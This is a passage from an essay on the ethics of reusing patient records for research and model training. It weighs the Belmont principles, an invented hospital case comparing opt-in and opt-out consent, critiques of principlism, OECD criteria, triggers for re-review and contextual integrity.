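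A lottery reduces this bias, and organisers can pay people, provide computers and meet where people already feel safe. But a jury that mirrors the population will include few members of any small group. If 2% of residents belong to an ethnic minority, a jury of 30 has about a 55% chance of including none of them unless the organisers reserve places. A project that could harm that group needs a separate discussion with its members, and a majority outside the group should not be able to overrule their objections.

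It is also unclear what authority a jury of 30 strangers has over everyone else's records, since voters didn't elect them and can't remove them. That is a good reason to leave final decisions to a minister or public body that voters or courts can hold to account. It doesn't justify leaving the public out, because nobody elected the experts on the access committee either. A public body can make a jury's role clear by saying at the start which decisions are open and explaining in writing why it rejected any of the jury's recommendations.

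The other objection is delay. If a regional data service received 200 applications a year and ten patients each spent an hour on every one, the reviews would take 2,000 hours of patients' time. The New South Wales jury took about 915 hours of jurors' time, and rules that a jury helps to write can apply to hundreds of projects. A service could use such rules for routine requests and send its patient panel only the unusual ones, such as a first deal with a company or a model with no fixed purpose.

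Ignoring the public can delay a programme longer than consulting it would. In June 2021, while the government was planning its new GP data programme, more than 1.3 million people in England registered the national opt-out, raising the opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. The government postponed the programme, and researchers still lost the records of people who might have stayed if someone had asked them earlier what terms they would accept.

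## Deciding when the principles conflict

A committee can estimate a project's risks and benefits, check who bears them and listen to the public, and still find that the Belmont principles support different decisions. The commissioners expected such conflicts and did not rank the three principles. They also saw that even a single principle can support opposing decisions, as in research in prisons. Respect for persons seems to require both letting prisoners volunteer like anyone else and protecting them from the pressure to agree that comes with being in prison.

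The Belmont Report comes closest to a rule for conflicts where it gives "special weight" to the risks and benefits to subjects but lets other people's interests justify the risks "on some occasions", if the subjects' rights have been protected.

Reuse nearly always relies on that exception, so the outcome depends on what counts as a right. If patients have a right to be asked, no benefit to others can excuse a hospital for not asking. If they have only the rights the law gives them, such as confidentiality and a chance to object, a hospital can satisfy the condition with an opt-out form and a good contract.

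The Commission did not list the rights it meant. It wrote that respect for persons demands voluntary and informed participation "in most cases", which suggests it allowed some exceptions. Its one absolute limit was that brutal or inhumane treatment is never justified, and reusing records is far less serious than that. It also did not quantify "special weight", so one committee could count a harm to a subject twice as heavily as a benefit to a stranger, while another committee reading the same passage could count it fifty times as heavily.

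### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. A hospital network holds records on 1,000,000 patients, including 100,000 from an ethnic minority. Each year 1% of each group deteriorates suddenly, or 9,000 majority patients and 1,000 minority patients. The network wants to train a model that warns staff in time. It can ask patients to opt in, or it can include everyone who does not opt out.

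| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority records used | 288,000 (32%) | 873,000 (97%) |
| Minority records used | 16,000 (16%) | 94,000 (94%) |
| Minority share of the dataset | 5.3% | 9.7% |
| Majority cases detected | 78% | 80% |
| Minority cases detected | 60% | 72% |
| Majority cases missed each year | 1,980 | 1,800 |
| Minority cases missed each year | 400 | 280 |
| All cases missed each year | 2,380 | 2,080 |
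| Expected identifications a year, with a 1% yearly chance of a leak | 152 | 484 |
| The same in a secure research environment, with a 0.1% chance | 15 | 48 |

The opt-out model misses 300 fewer cases a year. Minority patients make up a tenth of the patients but account for 120 of those cases, or 40% of the gain.

The last two rows assume that a leak exposes the whole dataset and that an outsider could identify 5% of the people in it. For opt-in, that gives an average of 304,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 152 people identified a year. In most years nobody would be identified, but after a single leak an outsider could identify about 15,000 people under opt-in and 48,000 under opt-out.

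### Consent first

People who put consent first would choose opt-in. If researchers can break a promise to ask for consent whenever they expect a large enough benefit, the promise protects patients least when researchers most want their data. The men at Tuskegee were also told that the doctors were helping them. On this view, missing 300 more cases is a serious loss, but it does not wrong anyone, because a patient who falls ill has no claim on a stranger's records. The British ethicist Raanan Gillon gave this position some support when he called respect for autonomy "first among equals", though that phrase still allows other principles to outweigh autonomy.

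The disagreement is mostly about people who express no choice. Under opt-out, the network excludes the 33,000 people who object. If everyone who would have opted in also stays, opt-out adds the records of 663,000 people, compared with opt-in, who have said neither yes nor no.

Suppose the network telephones a random sample of these silent patients and 90% say they would be glad to help. Opt-out would then use about 66,000 people's records against their wishes, while opt-in would leave out about 597,000 people who wanted to be included. Anyone who values consent as a way to carry out people's wishes should switch to opt-out, unless using an unwilling person's record is more than nine times as bad as leaving out a willing person's. But some people value consent as permission. For them, the survey is no reason to switch, just as a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who hasn't answered,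 however likely the patient is to agree.

The conflict also depends on how well the network asks for consent. In published studies of opt-in for routine data, the average consent rate was 84%, far above the 32% and 16% here. If staff spent five minutes with each of the million patients, the work would take about 83,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 50 people. A network that can afford this might get nearly all of the benefit with consent, and if a network says it can't afford it, it should have to show the committee its budget.

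### Benefit first, with safeguards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, argues instead in *We have a lot of valuable health data* (2025) that consent does not always work, and that a clear public interest combined with strong protections can serve people better. The paper names Australia, Finland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom as countries whose laws explicitly allow health data to be used without consent on this basis. The protections it describes include secure environments, strict access controls, staff training and measures to manage re-identification.

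Putting benefit first should also make a committee stricter about projects with little benefit. Laws in some places require that sharing identifiable data without consent be in the public interest, but they don't require this for de-identified data. Smedinga, Ballantyne and Schaefer argue in *Why de-identified data sharing for research should be in the public interest* that data platforms have sound ethical reasons to apply the same test to de-identified data. That seems right, because removing names lowers the risk of sharing but gives no reason to accept the risk that remains.

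A committee that puts benefit first would choose opt-out in a secure research environment. The network would then expect 48 identifications a year, compared with 15 if it put opt-in data in the same environment. Opt-out therefore adds 33 identifications a year for 300 more detections, or about one for every nine. Comparing the 48 with the 152 expected from opt-in outside the secure environment would wrongly suggest that opt-out is also better for privacy. Outside that environment, opt-out would add 332 identifications, which is more than one for each extra detection.

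These ratios give "special weight" a rough meaning. With the secure environment, opt-out is the better choice unless one identification counts for more than about nine detections. Without it, opt-out is already the worse choice when the two count equally.

But the extra detections help patients only if they lead to better outcomes. If staff can change the outcome for only one in ten of the extra patients, 30 people benefit each year, and the 33 identifications are no longer small by comparison. If the warnings arrive after doctors have already noticed the problem, as they often did with Epic's first sepsis model, hardly anyone benefits, and the case for opt-out fails. The majority's gain is also uncertain. It accounts for 180 of the 300 detections but depends on a difference of 2 percentage points, and a test on 1,800 majority cases would have a margin of error of almost 2 points on each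 figure. A committee that puts benefit first therefore has the strongest reason to insist on a trial.

### Justice as a limit

Hummel and Braun describe the conflict using an old distinction in moral philosophy between the good and the right. The good is what makes lives go well, such as health and knowledge, while the right is what impartial standards require. They think sharing health data generally promotes the good but may threaten the right. They worry about unfair models, unequal access to the resulting medicine, and the pressure that continuous tracking of health data can put on how people behave.

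Philosophers disagree about whether justice belongs to the good or the right. W. D. Ross eventually placed it among the goods, whereas Jürgen Habermas seems to treat it as part of the right, and Hummel and Braun follow Habermas. If justice is one good among several, enough extra detections can outweigh an unfair result, but if it belongs to the right, it limits what anyone may do in pursuit of benefits.

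They also separate justice from solidarity, which means knowingly doing more for others than one owes them. Many of the 663,000 patients who didn't reply may never have read the letter, so the network can't describe their records as gifts. It would have to show that using the records is just, without relying on the patients' generosity.

In the invented case, a limit based on justice counts against opt-in, which shows that consent and fairness can conflict. The opt-in model's detection rate is 18 percentage points lower for the minority than for the majority, compared with 8 points lower for the opt-out model. Under opt-in, all patients would get the worse model, including the minority patients who opted in.

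The committee still has to decide where the limit lies. Suppose it allows a gap of at most 10 points. Opt-out would pass, but the network could also make opt-in pass by lowering the majority's detection rate from 78% to 70%, which would miss 720 more cases and help nobody. A minimum detection rate for each group works better. If the minimum is 70%, opt-in fails because the model detects only 60% of cases among minority patients, while opt-out passes with 72%. If the minimum is 75%, both fail, and the network would have to recruit more minority patients, improve the model or keep it out of use.

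All of this assumes that more records from the minority would improve the model for them. If the problem is the labels, because staff recognise deterioration later in minority patients, detection might stay at 60% however many records the network adds. The minority would then supply 78,000 more records, face about 4 more identifications a year in the secure environment (39 outside it), and gain nothing. In that case, justice would count against opt-out. A small pilot could test whether more records improve detection before the network takes everyone's.

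The minority's opt-in rate, half that of the majority, also needs explaining. It may reflect letters sent in the wrong language, or fear that records will reach the police or immigration officials. If fear is the reason, being identified could harm a minority patient far more than a majority patient, and the equal weights used so far would be wrong. It is hard to defend taking minority patients' records for their own good without first asking them why fewer opted in.

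### Specifying and balancing

Beauchamp, who had worked on the Belmont Report, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with the theologian James Childress in 1979. They use four principles instead of Belmont's three because they separate the duty not to harm from the duty to help. They took from Ross the idea of a prima facie duty, one that binds unless a stronger duty conflicts with it. If a doctor breaks a promise in order to save a life, the promise still mattered, and she may owe an apology to the person she made it to.

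One way to handle a conflict between principles is to make them more specific until they are compatible, a method the philosopher Henry Richardson set out in 1990. A committee adds details of who, when and how to a general rule. For example, "Ask patients before using their records" might become "Ask patients before using identifiable records, unless asking would leave a group with a much worse model, the records stay in a secure environment, and everyone has had a real chance to object." The Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent specify the consent requirement in this way.

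A specific rule lets researchers predict what a committee will decide, but people can write the rule to include an exception they already wanted. Testing the rule on other cases is a partial check. The rule above would also let a network use psychotherapy notes for a model with a trivial purpose, as long as opt-in made the model worse for some group. The committee would probably reject that result and add a condition about how much the model matters.

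Balancing is for the conflicts that remain, and Beauchamp and Childress try to constrain it with conditions. Roughly, anyone who overrides a principle must have better reasons for doing so than for following it, and a realistic chance of achieving their aim. They must also have no preferable alternative, infringe the principle no more than the aim requires, try to reduce the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially.

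In the invented case, these conditions rule out opt-out without a secure environment, because a smaller infringement would achieve the same aim. They rule out opt-out of any kind if the network could afford to ask people in person. The network would also have to tell patients what it had done and, if the model performs as well without the free-text notes, leave them out. But the conditions don't settle the original disagreement, which was whether 300 detections are a better reason than the silence of 663,000 people.

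### Do the principles only list concerns?

In 1990 the American philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked this approach and named it principlism. They argued that a real moral principle summarises a theory and can be used to decide what to do. John Stuart Mill's principle of utility does this, whatever its faults. The principles of bioethics are closer to chapter headings, listing topics such as autonomy and harm without showing how to reason about them. Clouser and Gert thought justice was the plainest example, since a committee can agree to "be just" without agreeing on how to distribute anything. The Belmont Report fits this description well, since it lists five formulas for distributing benefits and burdens without choosing among them.

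They also objected that the principles come from theories that contradict each other, with nothing to connect them. Respect for autonomy draws heavily on Kant and beneficence on Mill, so conflicts are to be expected. Clouser later complained that bioethics textbooks in effect invite readers to pick whichever theory suits the case.

The hypothetical case partly supports the criticism. People who put consent, benefit or justice first can all quote the Belmont Report accurately and still disagree about what the network should do.

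Gert's own system has ten moral rules, such as "do not deceive" and "keep your promises", and a test for breaking them. Someone who wants to break a rule should ask whether an impartial, rational person could accept everyone knowing that such violations are allowed. This is a good test for data reuse because it would have exposed the weakness of care.data, which depended on many people not noticing. But Gert accepted that impartial, rational people sometimes disagree, and they could well disagree about a properly advertised opt-out, so his system is tidier than Belmont but leaves much the same cases undecided.

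Defenders reply that Clouser and Gert judged the principles before anyone had specified them. Gert's rules also need specifying, since a hospital can't tell from "keep your promises" whether a promise of confidentiality covers coded data in a locked system. Gillon goes further, claiming that four principles can explain and justify every substantive claim in medical ethics. That is too strong, because the same principles can justify both opt-in and opt-out, so they don't explain why one of them is right.

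A more modest defence is that people with different moral theories, such as a Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian on the same committee, can share the principles without first agreeing on a theory. But Toulmin, the Belmont commissioners' staff philosopher, recalled that the commissioners mostly agreed about particular cases and disagreed when they explained their reasons. This is awkward for principlism. It suggests that committees should compare a new project with cases they have already decided, and use the principles to check that they haven't overlooked anything.

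Even as a checklist, the principles rule out some options. The network can choose opt-in or opt-out, each with or without a secure environment. If it can afford the environment and the research works as well there, all three positions rule out the two options without it. The committee then has two options left and knows which facts would decide between them, which is more help than Clouser and Gert's criticism implies. The principles also give the committee a reason to consider the minority's detection rate, which US regulations do not require it to do.

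### The OECD's criteria

Newer frameworks are meant to settle some of the questions Belmont left open. In October 2026, the OECD warned that countries lack criteria for the secondary use of health data. It proposed a set to help them judge when it is ethical to use medical data for research or for managing health systems (Redacción Médica, *Entre la privacidad y la innovación*, 2026). Including management is an advance on Belmont, which covers only research, because a hospital can avoid research review by calling its model a service improvement.

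An OECD paper from June 2025 had already named conditions for relying on the public interest in place of consent, following round tables of legal experts, policymakers and members of the public. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Facilitating the secondary use of health data for public interest purposes* (2025), a draft summary of that paper, lists three:

- the project only analyses data and involves no physical intervention
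- obtaining individual consent is impossible or impractical
- safeguards against misuse are in place

The invented model meets the first condition, and the secure environment largely meets the third. The second is harder to meet because, although the network can clearly ask people, since 304,000 would say yes, it can't get an answer from everyone at a reasonable cost.

The Cabinet Office of Japan also records a wider ground, under which the law should provide an alternative when asking for consent is incompatible with achieving a public interest in health. That would cover the invented case, because asking for consent produces a model that misses 300 more patients. It would also cover many other cases, because almost any dataset gets worse when some people decline to join it. A government that adopted this ground without a threshold would in effect put benefit first. A sensible threshold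 would require the applicant to show how much worse the model becomes when people are asked for consent, and for whom.

These conditions are more specific than Belmont. They replace "on some occasions" with tests that a legislature could write into law and a court could check. They also cover cross-border projects, where one country may accept public interest as a legal basis and its neighbour may not. The OECD wants compatible rules rather than identical laws, which is realistic given that it reports trust in data sharing, even with anonymisation, ranging from 88% in Israel to 55% in the United Kingdom. But none of the three conditions concerns who benefits. A model that detected no minority cases could satisfy all three, so a committee would still need Belmont's principle of justice.

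### Reviewing reuse when something changes

Suppose the network chooses opt-out, trains the model and, two years later, wants to license it to a company that will sell it to other hospitals. The original approval is still on file. *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, by Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, warns reviewers against treating such a document as proof that the new use is justified. The paper calls this mistake the continuity trap and argues that careful people acting in good faith can make it, because approval records are easier to inspect than patients' expectations.

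Their 2026 proposal is to review reuse again only when it changes in kind. Repeating a study with the same variables, or running a new analysis within the same research programme, would not normally need another review. The triggers are:

- a transformation of the data or material that is hard to reverse
- applying old categories, such as ancestry labels, to new populations, places or periods
- an expanded use, such as commercial sale, transfer abroad or law enforcement
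- results likely to produce claims about groups, sensitive inferences, unequal deployment or damage to reputations
- the lack of a credible way to hold users to account, contest the use, test it locally, share benefits or withdraw

When one of these occurs, the investigators write a one- or two-page statement, which reviewers may dispute. The statement covers whether the data can be traced, whether their labels still mean the same thing, whether the original permission or public justification extends to the new use, and whether the people affected can object or share in the value. The reviewers identify the weakest of these four points and require a safeguard that addresses it.

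The network's licence would meet the third trigger. Tracing would be no problem, since the network knows where every record came from, but the labels might be unreliable. If the network defined deterioration as a transfer to intensive care, some patients at a hospital with few intensive care beds will deteriorate without ever getting the label. The permission looks even weaker, because the letter to patients described a model for the network's own wards. More audit logs wouldn't fix that, but a new notice with another chance to object might, as might a contract that limits what the company can do.

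Adebamowo and colleagues treat permission as broader than consent. Disease registers often operate without consent, and their authority comes from a legitimate public purpose, proportionate use of data and safeguards against misuse. When the purpose changes, that authority may lapse even if nobody has broken a rule. The dispute over training Foresight on GP records collected for the pandemic closely fits this description.

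The proposal also gives affected groups a role, which Belmont does not. A group should have a voice when researchers can foresee claims about it, its members are reasonably identifiable, the likely harms or benefits are more than trivial, and a representative exists or could be found. If nobody can yet represent the group, reviewers should record that as a finding instead of treating the group as if it had no interest.

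With triggers, committees would revisit Belmont's single judgment, with less work than reviewing everything again. Triggers complement the continuing oversight that Inoue wants, since somebody has to notice that a use has changed before a trigger can work. But training a model is hard to reverse, so the first trigger, read strictly, would apply to nearly every machine-learning project and save committees little time. The exemption for internal quality improvement that makes no claims about groups and has no commercial output also leaves much the same gap as the US rules do. A later sale would trigger a review, but only after the network had used the records.

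The framework also helps committees find a project's faults more than it helps them decide whether the project is worth doing. Proportionality is part of the permission, but none of the four matters is how many patients the model would help, so a committee could fix the weakest point of a useless project and approve it.

### Contextual integrity

Patients often object to uses of their data that harm nobody and break no law, and neither consent nor risk fully explains why. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered an explanation, which she called contextual integrity. People want their information to move in ways that fit the setting in which they gave it, rather than simply to stay secret. A woman who tells her doctor about her drinking expects the doctor to tell a liver specialist, but would be appalled if the doctor told her sister, however sympathetic the sister might be.

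Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared. A new practice that changes any of these may violate the norms of the setting. In the invented case, the subject, the sender and much of the information stay the same.

| Flow of the network's records | Recipient | Terms |
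|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | Staff who treat the patient | In confidence, to help her |
| Training the warning model | Analysts who never meet her | In a secure environment, to help later patients |
| Licensing the data to an insurer | Company staff | Under contract, to set prices |

The second flow changes who receives the data and on what terms, but it still serves patients' health. If the insurer holds the data just as securely, the expected number of patients identified would be the same for the third flow, but that flow serves a different purpose.

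Adebamowo and colleagues use the idea to explain why giving immunisation records to immigration officials would be wrong. A health service may collect such records without consent because they protect everybody from disease. Using them to find people for deportation breaks the expectations that made the collection acceptable, and may frighten families away from vaccination. Outbreaks could then harm people who were never in danger of deportation.

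If reviewers applied only existing norms, contextual integrity would favour whatever people are used to. If hospitals had never used records for research, every study would count as a violation, including the ones that showed smoking causes cancer. Nissenbaum addresses this with a second stage. Reviewers treat a departure from existing norms as a warning, then ask whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, and how it affects people's interests and freedom. This still requires balancing. Contextual integrity helps reviewers identify which change needs defending, which Belmont does not, but it gives them no formula for weighing 300 detected cases against a change that patients didn't expect.

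Patients may also disagree about what the norms are. A patient from the majority may see the warning model as a natural extension of hospital care, while one from a minority whose family has had trouble with officials may assume that information leaving the ward could end up anywhere. To find the norm, the network would have to ask both groups what they understood when they handed over their information, preferably before choosing the default. It can't find the norm by consulting its lawyers or averaging the two opinions.
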